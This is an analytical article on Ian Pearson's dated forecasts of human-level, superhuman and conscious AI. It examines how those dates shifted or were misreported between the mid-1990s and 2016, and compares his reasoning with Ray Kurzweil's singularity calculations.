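# Ian Pearson's forecasts of superhuman AI and the singularity

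## Who Ian Pearson is and what his forecasts measure

Ian Pearson is a British futurologist who forecast technology and its social effects for the telecommunications company BT from 1991 to 2007 and then ran his own consultancy, Futurizon. From the mid-1990s he gave dates by which computers would match human intelligence, surpass it or become conscious, most of them between 2015 and 2025. Much of the record consists of press interviews, in which reporters often paraphrased him. To judge whether he was right about 2015 or 2020, readers need to know which of these events he meant and whether he expected it then or only thought it possible.

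### Career and work at BT

Pearson graduated in applied mathematics and theoretical physics from Queen's University, Belfast, in 1981, according to Speakers Den's *Ian Pearson*, an agency biography. He spent the next four years at Shorts Missile Systems. Travolution's *Profile* describes his work there as ranging from mechanical engineering to simulating battlefield strategy. In 1985 he joined BT Laboratories as a performance analyst and later worked on network design, cybernetics and mobile systems.

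His biographers disagree about whether futurology was his whole job after 1991. The World Academy of Art and Science's *Pearson, Ian* calls him BT's "full-time futurologist", while the London Speaker Bureau writes that he "doubled as" one. When Travolution profiled him fourteen years into the post, he was also working on technical projects, including machine consciousness and advanced computing, which fits the Bureau's description better.

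BT had a commercial reason to employ such a person. Peter Cochrane, who ran the company's research in the late 1990s, said in AFCEA's *British Researchers Plan Future Electronic Society* that BT no longer regarded itself as a telephone company and followed technical and social trends to plan its future systems. Cochrane's staff also sold foresight to clients. In one exercise, three BT experts and three of a client's best employees designed an imaginary company meant to put the client out of business.

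In *Future shock*, Pearson described his role as tracking technology trends, guessing what would come next and working out the effect on business and society. He presented his conclusions on request, mostly to customers outside BT, from small academic groups to multinationals. Most of *Future shock* is a comic sketch of a bad day in 2020, in which a lavatory and a fridge conspire over their owner's diet. It ends with people moving their minds into computers, an idea Pearson proposed seriously elsewhere. He told Travolution that his work was like driving through fog, where a driver may misread a distant shape but would be foolish not to look.

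Pearson explained his method to the website ITWales in an interview excerpted in *Interview of BT Futurologist Ian Pearson* (Nova, 2006). When he learned that somebody was researching a field, he combined that work with everyone else's, asked what products companies could make from it in a decade or so, and discarded the ones people would not want, such as a networked home whose owner can close the curtains from the office. He said he had only common sense and some business intuition for this filtering, and that he had given up trying to keep pace with all new technology in about 1993 or 1994. The filter suits consumer goods but is less useful for predicting when a thinking machine will arrive, because the main doubt there is whether anyone can build one, and demand hardly matters.

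Pearson sometimes spoke as though his dates rested on his own AI research, with results that outsiders had not seen. Hixson (2002), in a mailing-list post titled *New Scientist Note*, quoted him from a debate on *New Scientist*'s website as saying that he was "working in the field of artificial intelligence" and already had a "prototype design", with a target date of 2010, for a machine whose intelligence might exceed a person's by a factor of 50,000 million. Finney (2002), in a reply titled *Re*, suspected a transcription error. On his own web page, Pearson predicted that computers would near the limits of physics only in 2048, with the capability of at least 1,000 million brains, so Finney guessed that the larger number described an ultimate limit and 2010 an early version.

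Pearson made a milder claim in BetaNews' *Excuse Me, I Have To Download* (2005), where he said "we're already looking at" how to structure a computer that could become conscious. Lifeboat Foundation's *Ian D. Pearson* adds that he had studied self-organisation and evolutionary software and hardware since 1989. Evolutionary software improves by variation and selection, without a programmer writing each change. So he had a long-standing technical interest in the subject and had at least sketched designs. But none of these accounts names an AI program he built or an experiment he ran, and he describes his method as following other people's research. His dates are best read as the view of an engineer who followed the field closely.

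### Five events that share the same dates

Pearson's forecasts cover hardware parity, human-level AI, superhuman AI, machine consciousness and the singularity. A machine can reach one of these without reaching the next.

*Hardware parity* is the point at which a computer performs as many operations per second as researchers estimate a human brain performs. It measures only speed. Pearson was talking about hardware parity when he told a newspaper in 2005 that the new PlayStation 3 was one percent as powerful as the brain and that a PlayStation 5 would probably equal it. A computer that fast could not hold a conversation if it had only payroll software. Cochrane made the same point when he told AFCEA that a laptop of the late 1990s had far more processing power than an ant, yet the ant was smarter. (He gave the ant 200 neurons, about a thousand times too few, but the comparison does not depend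 on the number.) The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts resemble Pearson's, also distinguished speed from ability, writing in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002) that very fast computers would still need "the software of human intelligence".

Pearson allowed for this gap in at least one place. In the *2005 BT Technology Timeline*, Neild and Pearson (2005) forecast a supercomputer as fast as the human brain for 2006–2010 and an equally fast desktop computer for 2013–2017. They forecast robots mentally superior to humans for the 2030s, about twenty years or more after the supercomputer.

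*Human-level AI* is a machine that matches people across the range of mental work, so passing a school examination is not enough to qualify. In *Technology Timeline*, Pearson (2000) expected that before 2020 a machine would catch up with human intelligence "in overall terms" but leave "a few things" that only people could do. This is a looser standard, closer to an average across abilities than to a match in each, so strictly his machine would not qualify either. How much looser it is depends on what the few things are. If they included running a laboratory or managing a project, most people would hesitate to call the machine their equal.

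*Superhuman AI* exceeds the best people across that same range. A machine that translates, keeps accounts and does physics only as well as a competent professional in each field would be human-level AI but not superhuman AI. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess and can do nothing else would be neither.

*Machine consciousness* means that a machine has experiences of its own, which is different from having abilities. The futurist David Wood argues in *brain simulation* that an AI could simulate emotions without having any, take people's jobs without being conscious, and act to preserve itself without feeling fear. His simplest example is a cruise missile, which is intelligent enough to find its target but has no inner life. A machine might therefore outperform every human without experiencing anything. A machine could also be conscious with very little ability. If mice feel pain,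 they are conscious, so a machine with a mouse's experiences would be conscious even if it couldn't add two numbers.

The *singularity* is a point at which machine intelligence drives change too fast for unaided humans to follow. The Daily Grail's *Singularity Backlash* describes the usual route to it: machine intelligence passes the human level, starts improving itself, and so grows exponentially. Kurzweil uses the word for a merger of human and machine intelligence, which he dates to 2045. The mouse-like machine would bring no singularity, and even a superhuman AI might not if it took decades to build and its owners never let it design a successor. On the web page that Finney quoted, Pearson put a few years between these stages, predicting that computers would catch up with humans by 2015 and start designing their own offspring, and that by 2020 even the smartest people would not understand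 some of what machines knew.

Elsewhere Pearson himself merged these events, and reporters who merged all five were often copying him. In *Wisdom received, over and out*, Pearson (2009) wrote of "strong AI, ie, conscious machines", although many writers use "strong AI" for human-level AI, whether conscious or not. He suggested that such machines could exist as early as 2020, would be capable of human levels of intelligence and would go on to become "vastly superior". He thus gave the same year for conscious machines and human-level AI, and no date for superhuman AI. He also remarked that present computers were not conscious, "whatever that means", so readers cannot tell when the forecast has come true.

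### How BT compiled its technology timeline

Many of the dates come from the BT technology timeline, a list of forecasts that the company published in a new edition every two or three years. Paul McIlroy produced the first edition in 1991, and Pearson edited several of the later ones. The compilers drew entries from journals, the internet, conversations with experts and their own thinking.

In the August 2005 edition of the BT timeline, Neild and Pearson sorted several hundred one-line entries under eighteen subjects, from artificial intelligence to wearable technology. Each entry has a date but no argument or probability. The nearer dates are overlapping five-year windows (2011–2015, 2013–2017, 2016–2020), and those from the 2020s on are whole decades. The editors listed magazines, the web, "chats with world experts", two newsletters and the previous BT timeline among their sources, so an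 entry could pass from one edition to the next without any new evidence.

The editors also did not reconcile the entries with one another. Video tattoos appear under medicine at 2008–2012 and under wearable technology at 2006–2010. The list puts robots "physically and mentally superior to humans" in the 2030s, but humanoid robots with polymer muscles and "strong AI" in the 2040s. These two robot entries are compatible if "strong AI" means consciousness, as it did for Pearson in 2009, but hard to reconcile if it means human-level ability. The list is therefore a collection of separate guesses, not the output of a single model of how AI would develop.

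The 2005 edition opens with a caveat. Neild and Pearson state that neither they nor BT took part in all the research behind the list, and that they do not necessarily approve of "what we are predicting will happen". But in the next sentence they write, "We are just saying they are possible", which is a weaker claim. A prediction can fail, but no outcome could count against the claim that an event is possible in the 2030s. The editors also invited readers to ask of each entry whether "the date is too soon or too late", which makes sense only if the date is a real estimate. However, they recommended the list as a way to start workshops and brainstorms too, where a provocative entry is as useful as a probable one. The caveat is a good reason not to treat an entry as BT's corporate position, but it does not reduce the dates in the main list to mere possibilities.

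### Earliest dates and expected dates

The timeline ended with a list of "wild cards", disruptive events that could happen at almost any time. The editors adapted this from an idea of John Petersen of the Arlington Institute, an American futures organisation. Unlike the timeline's other dates, the year given for a wild card is the earliest in which the event could happen.

The 2001 edition gives both an earliest possible date and an expected date for nearly the same event. Among its wild cards, computers and robots become superior to humans in 2015 at the earliest. In its main list, robots become "physically and mentally superior to humans" in 2030. The two entries are consistent, because someone can believe that machines cannot overtake people before 2015 and will probably do so around 2030.

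If a newspaper printed the wild card under the headline "Robots superior to humans by 2015", the headline would mean *T* ≤ 2015. Dropping "earliest" and adding "by" would reverse the inequality and bring the forecast forward by fifteen years. If 2015 then ended without superior robots, that would refute the headline but not the wild card, because only superior robots before 2015 could refute the wild card.

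The other wild cards make it odd to read the list as a set of forecasts. The 2005 edition still gives 2015 for superior computers and robots, and its entries for 2005 include an asteroid strike, global nuclear war and the arrival of extraterrestrials. Pearson and Neild published that edition in August 2005 and did not expect all three events before the end of the year.

In January 2002 the press reported the main entry correctly. The *Daily Telegraph*, in a report partly reproduced in a mailing-list post headed *ROBOT*, gave 2030 for robots superior to people. The reports of other entries were less clear. The *Telegraph* said machines would be "smart enough to pass a GCSE exam", the test that English pupils sit at sixteen, by 2006. On the same day Wakefield (2002), in *Peering into the future*, told BBC readers that the first robot would have passed its GCSEs by 2010. Perhaps one reporter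 gave the date by which a machine would be able to pass and the other the date by which one would have done so, but neither article explains the difference.

In 2005, press coverage turned an earliest possible date into a forecast, after Pearson gave a newspaper interview about copying minds into computers. A forum thread, *brain downloads possible by 2050*, quotes the original article as saying that it "would be possible" to build a fully conscious computer with superhuman intelligence "as early as 2020". BetaNews reported that a conscious computer "could be" available by 2020. Engadget's *Pearson sees downloaded brains in our future* (2005) reported that Pearson "thinks we'll see" conscious computers with superhuman intelligence by that year.

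The same thing happened to Pearson's 2009 essay. He had written that conscious machines were possible as early as 2020, and that regulation might delay them because it would be unwise to build them before people could link their own brains to computers. In a letter published in Times Higher Education a week later, a reader attributed to him the view that technical progress "will deliver conscious machines by 2020", and criticised that forecast. The reader had left out both the word "possible" and the potential delay from regulation.

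Careless retelling does not explain every early date, however. In an essay on the future branches of the human species, reproduced in *The Future*, Pearson wrote that computers "will probably surpass us in intelligence around 2015". The words "probably" and "around" indicate that 2015 was his expected date, as 2030 was in the main list of the 2001 timeline. Silicon Republic also reported from a press briefing that he predicted AI smarter than humans within ten years.

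## The dates he gave and how they moved

Between about 1995 and 2016, Pearson dated the arrival of intelligent or conscious machines at least a dozen times. The year reported in the press moved from 2015 to 2025, while the predicted wait shrank from about twenty years to ten or less. His date for any single event hardly moved, although the changing years make him look like a forecaster who kept postponing. He changed the event and the strength of his wording along with the year.

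### The mid-1990s essay and the examination ladder

Pearson's oldest forecast is probably in his essay *Future Branches on the Human Tree*, where he expected computers to surpass people around 2015. The surviving copy is undated, but he writes that "even in 1995" people had made silicon chips that could connect to human nerve cells, which suggests he wrote the essay that year or soon after. He uses "we" throughout, so he may have had co-authors, but the copy names only him and no original publication has been found.

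Pearson called the new machine intelligence *Robotus primus* and stressed that the name referred to the mind; the robot body was "merely a tool". He expected people to catch up "perhaps just a few years" after machines had drawn level, through a direct two-way link between brain and computer. The 2015 date was therefore for superhuman AI. He gave no separate date for machine consciousness, but he seems to have assumed that *Robotus primus* would be conscious, because he expected people to enjoy "a shared consciousness" with it.

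In his 2000 paper for the *BT Technology Journal*, Pearson gave a looser date, saying that machines would catch up with people "in overall terms" before 2020. He also expected that by 2020 synthetic intelligence would produce most new knowledge and that people would not understand some of it. Such a machine would be superhuman at research but still unable to do the "few things" that only people could do. According to *High-Tech Life-Forms Are on the Way*, an undated news brief, he told the World Future Society the same thing in almost the same words, so the two sources count as one forecast.

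The 2001 edition of the BT timeline was more detailed. It forecast that an "AI entity" would pass a GCSE in 2010, gain a degree in 2013 and a PhD in 2016, and win a Nobel Prize in 2018. In January 2002 Pearson gave BBC News an even easier milestone, saying that by 2006 it would be "quite possible" to ask a robot general questions that nobody had prepared it for and get a response.

The clearest revision in Pearson's record is in the 2005 edition, where he and Neild moved the PhD and the Nobel Prize back to the 2020s. The GCSE stayed roughly where it had been, at 2008–2012, and the degree slipped a little, to 2013–2017. The switch from single years to ranges could explain a small shift, but not the new dates for the PhD and the Nobel Prize, because the 2005 list has a 2016–2020 range and its only academic step is a master's degree. The PhD's predicted date moved back at least four years in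 the four years between editions, so the editors thought it no closer than before.

The date for robots "physically and mentally superior to humans" barely moved, from 2030 in the 2001 edition to the 2030s in 2005. It need not conflict with the 2015 date for superhuman AI, because these robots must surpass humans both physically and mentally. Slow progress in motors and artificial muscles could delay them until 2030 even if computers were smarter than people in 2015.

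### Conscious computers and the year 2020

Pearson gave a date for a conscious computer in an interview that the *Observer* published on 22 May 2005. AFP's *Death Could Be Averted By 'Downloaded Brains', British Futurologist Says* (2005) quotes him as saying that not everyone agreed, but he had concluded that it was "possible to make a conscious computer with superhuman levels of intelligence before 2020". In the same interview he said that "realistically by 2050 we would expect" to copy minds into machines. The contrast between "possible" and "expect" makes it more likely that he chose "possible" deliberately.

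Three months later he and Neild gave 2015 as the earliest date for three related wild cards: self-aware machine intelligence, computers that think like humans, and computers and robots superior to humans. That date is consistent with the *Observer* interview, since an earliest date of 2015 allows for an event before 2020.

Meanwhile Pearson kept 2015 as his date for intelligence. A Travolution profile from about this time reported that by 2015 machines "more intelligent than us" would do both manual and mental work, leaving people with jobs such as hairdressing and teaching children. In September 2006, according to Slashdot's *BT Futurologist On Smart Yogurt and the $7 PC* (2006), he told ITWales that the first computers as smart as people would appear by 2015. One Slashdot reader called this bolder than the forecasts of many believers in strong AI, who traditionally put it 20 to 30 years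 away. Both reports are summaries, so either may have left out a qualifier such as "perhaps". But they agree with the mid-1990s essay and with the web page of about 2002, on which Pearson predicted that computers would catch up with humans by 2015.

Pearson returned to 2020 in his 2009 essay for Times Higher Education, giving it as the earliest date for conscious machines. In a letter replying to the essay, Greg Michaelson compared this with the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's 1962 prediction of artificial intelligence by the mid-1990s. Michaelson thought the field was still nowhere near achieving this, because nobody had given machines a grasp of what language refers to in the real world.

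By late 2015, judging by the events he mentioned, Pearson had told the website Trusted Reviews that a conscious computer smarter than people could exist within ten years. In 2016 he told Tech Insider, in an interview carried by Business Insider, that it was very feasible for computers to gain consciousness by 2025. He said Google's AI company DeepMind "isn't there yet", but that by 2020 "it's possible their computer could be superhuman and could be conscious". The heading above this passage refers to machines thinking like humans, rather than being conscious, "as early as 2025". It made Pearson sound more cautious than he was, because he had given 2020 as a possible date.

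### How much of the shift is real

In the table, the distance is the number of years between Pearson's statement and the date he gave. Where he gave an earliest possible date, the distance is the shortest wait he thought possible.

| When he spoke | Where | What he dated | Year given | Distance in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1995 | Pearson's *Robotus primus* essay | Computers surpass human intelligence | Around 2015, "probably" | About 20 |
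| 2000 | Pearson in the *BT Technology Journal* | Machines match human intelligence overall | Before 2020 | Under 20 |
| 2001 | BT timeline, main list | AI entity wins a Nobel Prize | 2018 | 17 |
| 2001 | BT timeline, main list | Robots superior in body and mind | 2030 | 29 |
| 2001 | BT timeline, wild cards | Computers and robots superior to humans | 2015 at the earliest | 14 |
| About 2002 | His own web page | Computers catch up with humans | By 2015 | About 13 |
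| About 2005 | Travolution | Machines more intelligent than people | By 2015 | About 10 |
| May 2005 | *Observer*, quoted by AFP | Conscious, superhuman computer | Before 2020, "possible" | Under 15 |
| August 2005 | Neild and Pearson, main list | Robots superior in body and mind | 2030s | 25–34 |
| August 2005 | Neild and Pearson, wild cards | Self-aware machines; machines superior to humans | 2015 at the earliest | 10 |
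| September 2006 | ITWales, summarised by Slashdot | Computers as smart as people | By 2015 | 9 |
| June 2009 | Times Higher Education | Conscious machines of human-level intelligence | 2020 at the earliest | 11 |
| Late 2015 | Trusted Reviews | Conscious computer smarter than people | Within ten years | Up to 10 |
| 2016 | Tech Insider, in Business Insider | Superhuman and conscious computer | By 2020, "possible" | 4 |
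| 2016 | Tech Insider, in Business Insider | Conscious computers | By 2025, very feasible | 9 |

Pearson gave the year as 2015 in his essay of about 1995 and as 2025 in the 2016 interview, so his date moved ten years later in roughly twenty-one years, or about half a year per year. By this crude measure, he falls about halfway between a forecaster who never revised the 2015 date and one who always said "twenty years from now", who would have given 2036 in the interview.

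The measure is crude because it compares forecasts of different events. In the essay, Pearson thought computers would probably surpass people in intelligence, and in 2016 he thought it feasible that they would become conscious. His forecasts for intelligence alone barely moved. He gave the date as 2015 in about 1995 and again in 2002, 2005 and 2006, and the "before 2020" in his 2000 paper is compatible with that. The predicted wait fell from twenty years to nine only because time passed. His date for a conscious, superhuman computer was just as steady. In 2005 he called it possible before 2020, and in 2016 he called it possible by 2020.

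The 2025 date is not clearly a postponement either, because Pearson gave it in the same interview as 2020 and with more confidence. Someone who thinks an event has a small chance of happening by 2020 will normally give it a larger chance by 2025 without having changed their mind.

He did, however, drop 2015 as the date by which computers would probably surpass people. In 2016 he said that DeepMind wasn't there yet and that a superhuman computer was only possible by 2020. He must have moved his estimate later by about five years or more, probably between 2006 and 2016, though he doesn't say so in any of these interviews. Nobody can measure the change exactly, because every date he gave after 2006 was for a machine that was conscious as well as intelligent.

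Pearson's method helps explain why "possible" and "probable" were blurred in his forecasts. He told ITWales, in the interview that Nova excerpted, that his team's discussions produced "a whole stack of possibilities", and that where people had good enough reasons to use a technology, "we can be fairly certain that people will actually do it". By that rule, anything both possible and wanted will almost certainly happen, and plenty of companies want a superhuman computer. So when Pearson said one was possible by 2020, he may have meant it almost as a prediction. The rule is sound for devices that engineers already know how to build, which in 2005 did not include a conscious computer.

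From 2009 he also attached a condition to building such machines. Arjun Kharpal of CNBC reported from Dubai in February 2018 that Pearson thought it unsafe to build superhuman machines before people could connect their brains to them directly. His mid-1990s essay had put the machines first and the link a few years later. His dates for the link also moved later, though they may refer to links of different depth. The 2005 timeline has a "full direct brain link" in the 2020s, but in 2016 he expected connections good enough to make people believe in a virtual world only around 2045 or 2050, and doubted that governments would allow mentally enhanced soldiers or executives. If developers had taken his advice and waited for the deeper link he forecast in 2016, superhuman AI would have come some twenty years after 2025. His later dates for superhuman AI therefore make more sense as estimates of when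 engineers could build it than as recommendations for when to build it.

### Comparison with other forecasters

Pearson's original forecast of twenty years was typical. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Kaj Sotala studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. The most common forecast was 15 to 25 years, and experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts. Armstrong called the published predictions "as confident as they are contradictory" when introducing a talk on the subject in the Uehiro Centre's *Singularity Summit*.

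By 2005 Pearson was bolder. The dates newspaper readers would have remembered were 2015, given in 2005 and 2006; 2020, given in 2009; and 2025, given in 2015 and 2016. Each was nine to eleven years away when he gave it. A forecaster who pushed the date back whenever it came near would produce this pattern, which also matches Pearson's habit of following research that might become "real technology in a decade or so". But a purely rolling forecast would not explain two facts in the table. He had already given 2015 about ten years before the Travolution profile, and in 2016 he still called 2020 possible.

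The sequence of Pearson's statements looks different when they are grouped by year than when they are grouped by event, so the grouping has to be chosen before the statements are judged. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) made a similar point about method in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They proposed a scheme for breaking down and classifying predictions, then tested their tools for judging predictions on five famous cases, including Kurzweil's.

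Another suspicion about AI forecasters is that they tend to predict that a technology they hope for will arrive just before the end of their own expected lifetimes. The writer Kevin Kelly named this pattern the Maes–Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Armstrong and Sotala looked for it in the 95 predictions they studied and did not find it.

The law does not fit Pearson well either. He graduated in 1981, so he was probably born around 1960 and would have been about 55 in 2015 and 65 in 2025, with decades of life expectancy left. He also did not simply look forward to a superhuman computer, and told Tech Insider that it "could be the beginning of the end". Copying minds into machines is the sort of hope the law describes, because it offers an escape from death. But he dated that to 2050, when he would be about ninety, which is later than he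 would have chosen for his own comfort, and he said that people who were not rich would probably have to wait until 2075 or 2080.

### Where the record ends

Pearson's last known date for conscious or superhuman AI comes from the 2016 interview. In Dubai in 2018 he said that AI "could be billions of times smarter than humans", but Kharpal reported no year. On 29 September 2019 he told Vicky Sayers, in *Bionic Britain?*, that people could keep AI from overtaking them only by becoming more like machines.

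Share Radio (2019) broadcast that interview again in August 2024. Pearson had given it three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but a listener could easily have taken it for his view of current AI. No later interview has come to light, nor has any comment from him on ChatGPT or on the passing of 2015 and 2020. He also wrote a blog, so he may have returned to the subject there.

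## His reasons and how they relate to Kurzweil's singularity

Pearson gave his reasons in essays, web pages and interviews over about twenty years, and together they form one argument. He expected computers to become as fast as the brain. Engineers would get the software by copying the brain or by letting programs evolve, and the resulting machines would then design better machines than people could. Kurzweil made much the same argument. Both men expected human-level AI to come before the joining of minds with machines, but they had very different views of the years in between.

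### Hardware parity and the PlayStation

In 2005, Pearson compared the PlayStation 3 to one percent of a human brain and the PlayStation 5 to a whole one, a comparison that BetaNews repeated. That hundredfold gain requires log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 doublings, or about 13 years at two years per doubling. Sony released the PlayStation 3 in November 2006, so parity would come around the beginning of 2020. Kurzweil, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, had also expected computers to exceed the brain's memory and processing capacity by 2020.

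The PlayStation 5 came out in November 2020, but it was much slower than Pearson expected. Sony advertised the PlayStation 3 at about 2 trillion arithmetic operations per second and the PlayStation 5 at about 10 trillion, a fivefold gain. The PlayStation 3 figure included graphics functions that programmers could not use for anything else, so the real gain was larger, though still well short of a hundredfold. If 2 trillion operations per second is one percent of a brain's capacity, a whole brain performs 2 × 10¹⁴ per second, and the PlayStation 5 reached five percent of that rate.

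Whether even 100 percent would have been parity depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Joe Carlsmith, who reviewed such estimates for the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2020, gave a main range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Pearson's implied figure lies inside that range, and the PlayStation 5 is at the bottom of it. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* put all living human brains together at 10²⁶, or roughly 10¹⁶ per person. Each factor of ten in the estimate delays hardware parity by 3.3 doublings, or between six and seven years. Two forecasters who agreed about the progress of computers but used opposite ends of Carlsmith's range would therefore date parity 26 years apart.

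The British roboticist Alan Winfield objected in 2006 that speed is not intelligence. He was right, but Pearson could agree, because he explained separately where the software would come from. Pearson's argument needs only the weaker claim that AI could not reach the human level until computers were fast enough. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, in *Singularity*, thought it "probably foolish" to expect human-level machines before hardware matched the brain. He allowed one far-fetched exception, a machine that thought like a person but very slowly.

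The language models of the 2020s support this weaker claim. Their developers needed far more computing power than earlier researchers could afford, and the models improved as more became available. But the developers trained them in data centres on thousands of chips at once, so the speed of a single console or desktop computer hardly mattered.

### Where the software was to come from

In his 2009 essay for Times Higher Education, Pearson relied on "more rapid reverse engineering of brain processes", a phrase Michaelson quoted in his reply. Reverse engineering the brain means working out how its circuits do something and then building a computer that does it the same way. Kurzweil had the same plan. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* he compared reverse engineering the brain to the Genome Project, the international effort to read all human DNA. He expected the software to be ready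 in time because, as AI Impacts reports, he thought the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were both doubling about once a year.

But more data does not automatically bring more understanding. An article in Skeptic gives the example of *C. elegans*, a worm with just over three hundred neurons and about seven thousand connections. Biologists had studied the worm for some forty years and mapped its whole nervous system, yet when the article appeared nobody had built a working computer model of it. The roboticist Hans Moravec cited the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg's rule of "downhill synthesis and uphill analysis", meaning that it is usually easier to build a circuit that behaves in a certain way than to explain how an existing one does so. Moravec therefore expected other approaches to AI to succeed before brain simulation.

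Pearson's other route was evolution, which he came to believe would produce "smart bacteria" within about two decades, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board*. De Garis and Korkin (2001), in *An artificial brain*, described a plan to evolve 75 million artificial neurons to control a robot kitten, and argued that evolution could produce circuits too complex for engineers to design. Taubes, in *Evolving A Conscious Machine*, reported that some computer scientists hoped chips that built themselves would turn out rather like brains.

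The hard part of evolving intelligence is testing which variants should survive. A computer can check whether a robot kitten walks, but nobody had a quick, automatic test for general intelligence. Even with a one-minute test, a thousand generations of a million candidates each would take a billion minutes, or about 1,900 years, on a single machine.

Language models were developed without reverse-engineering the brain or evolving software. Their developers start with a network of simple units loosely inspired by neurons and train it to predict the next word in a large amount of text. A procedure called back-propagation calculates how much each connection contributed to an error, so that each can be adjusted slightly. This requires no map of the brain, so the reverse-engineering premise turned out to be unnecessary. Pearson's evolutionary premise was closer, since nobody writes the finished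 program line by line and its makers only partly understand it. But back-propagation calculates which way to change each connection, whereas evolution finds useful changes by trial and error.

The same models weakened Michaelson's objection that machines could not connect words to what they refer to, a problem he wanted researchers to give the same priority as the Human Genome Project. Bill Hibbard's answer, in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, has held up better. He pointed out that Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy*, had learned language from statistics of online text. Once machines could connect such statistics with sensory data, he argued, anyone who told them they did not understand language would lose the debate. Philosophers still dispute whether language models understand anything, but developers did not need a theory of meaning to build machines that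 translate, answer questions and argue.

In *Biomimetic insights for machine consciousness*, Pearson (2018) wrote that networks trained by back-propagation could reach "extremely good levels of artificial intelligence" but never consciousness. He had told the *Observer* in 2005 that consciousness was "just another sense", and he explained this idea in the 2018 essay. In the brain, large groups of neurons feed their signals back to themselves. He thought these loops acted as a short-term memory and gave the brain time to sense its own sensing. Following Moravec, he also thought the neurons had to be analogue, with signals that vary continuously, because a digital computer would only simulate the process. He wrote that conscious machines could arrive "in no time" if researchers switched to feedback.

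He added that he might be "talking nonsense". His theory leaves a large gap, because a thermostat that monitors its own sensor also senses its sensing in a way, and few people think it has experiences. Kurzweil disagreed that analogue parts were needed. In his 2024 book, which The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* reviewed, he argued that consciousness probably comes from how a brain arranges information, so the material should not matter, just as a photograph looks the same from a disk or a memory stick. By 2018 Pearson thought intelligence and consciousness needed different machines, though he had not distinguished the two in 2009, and this change is important for judging his forecasts.

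### Self-improvement feedback

The last premise predates both men's forecasts. According to *Modelling the Threat from AI* (2025), I. J. Good, who had worked at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, introduced it in the early 1960s. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. On the web page that Finney quoted in 2002, Pearson added that each generation would take less time to arrive than the one before.

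A simple model shows how much depends on that addition. Suppose the first machine-designed generation takes two years and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before. If *r* is 0.8, any number of generations fits within 2 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 10 years, and progress keeps accelerating until it reaches a physical limit. If *r* is 1, a new generation appears every two years. If *r* is above 1, because each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress slows.

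Pearson assumed that *r* was below 1 because the designers would keep getting smarter. But smarter designers may face harder problems, and they may still have to wait for factories to make chips and for experiments to finish. AI systems now do some of the work of AI research, so the loop exists, but that isn't enough to determine *r*.

Pearson's dates imply slower growth than he describes. Going from the capability of one brain in 2015 to that of 1,000 million brains in 2048 takes 30 doublings in 33 years, or one every 13 months. That is faster than the two-year doubling in the PlayStation calculation, but too slow to call an explosion.

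In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, Bishop rejected the conclusion that such progress would make people redundant. He took the danger of autonomous machines seriously, but expected AI to do good as long as people stayed involved in its decisions.

### Kurzweil's route to 2045

Kurzweil predicts that by 2029 an AI will be able to "do everything that any human ...", as quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). He also bet that by then a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. He expects the merger that he calls the singularity in 2045.

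AI Impacts reconstructed the calculation behind 2045 from the 2005 book:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second.
2. The world will by then spend about $10¹² a year on computing, enough for 10⁹ such purchases. Each year's new hardware will therefore perform 10²⁶ computations per second, as many as all living human brains.
3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶, so a year's new hardware will perform 10³⁵, a billion times as many as all human brains.
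4. Kurzweil regarded the change in the early 2030s as too small to count as a singularity and the later one as large enough.

AI Impacts saw no reason for the threshold to be a billion brains' worth of hardware for every living person, since hardware equal to all of humanity's brains might already transform the world. It also objected that Kurzweil predicted fast progress in software but didn't estimate how many years it would take.

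The calculation also requires hardware to improve a billionfold in about 13 years, from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶. That takes 30 doublings, or one every five months or so. In June 2024 Kurzweil said on the radio programme Science Friday (*‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, 2024) that the computing power a dollar buys had followed "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph" for 81 years, rising from 0.000007 to 135 billion calculations per second. That is 54 doublings, or one every 18 months. A straight line there means a constant doubling time, and at this rate the same billionfold gain would take 45 years.

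In that interview he also said he had estimated that human ability needed about a trillion calculations per second, which is hard to reconcile with his argument. That is about a ten-thousandth of what his book implies, and at 135 billion per dollar it costs less than eight dollars. He may have misspoken, but if the figure is right, hardware stopped being the obstacle long ago and his 2029 date depends entirely on software.

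In 2024 Kurzweil nevertheless stood by both dates, though he said a machine would probably pass the Turing test before 2029. He seems to have lowered the gain in intelligence he expects by 2045. He had earlier said that merging with machines would multiply human intelligence a billionfold, but The New Republic quotes "many millions-fold" from his new book. He told Science Friday that cloud computing doubles every year, which would give a similar figure, since 21 doublings from 2024 to 2045 come to about a two-millionfold increase.

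### Machines first, then the merger

Kurzweil's singularity is essentially a brain link that most people use. Kurzweil told Science Friday that people would think partly in their own brains and partly in the cloud, and that answers would appear in their minds without typing. In his account, a machine that matches people in 2029 is only a step toward that link.

Pearson's mid-1990s essay puts the events in the same order, with perhaps only a few years between them. He thought that those who accepted the brain link would soon be so far ahead of those who refused it that they would amount to a new species, *Homo cyberneticus*. Some would also choose genes that worked well with electronics and become *Homo hybridus*. As more of their thinking moved into the machine, they would stop needing their bodies and become *Homo machinus*, minds that could exist in many places at once, travel at the speed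 of light and keep backup copies of themselves. He expected *Homo machinus* to work closely with the machine intelligence *Robotus primus* and perhaps converge with it.

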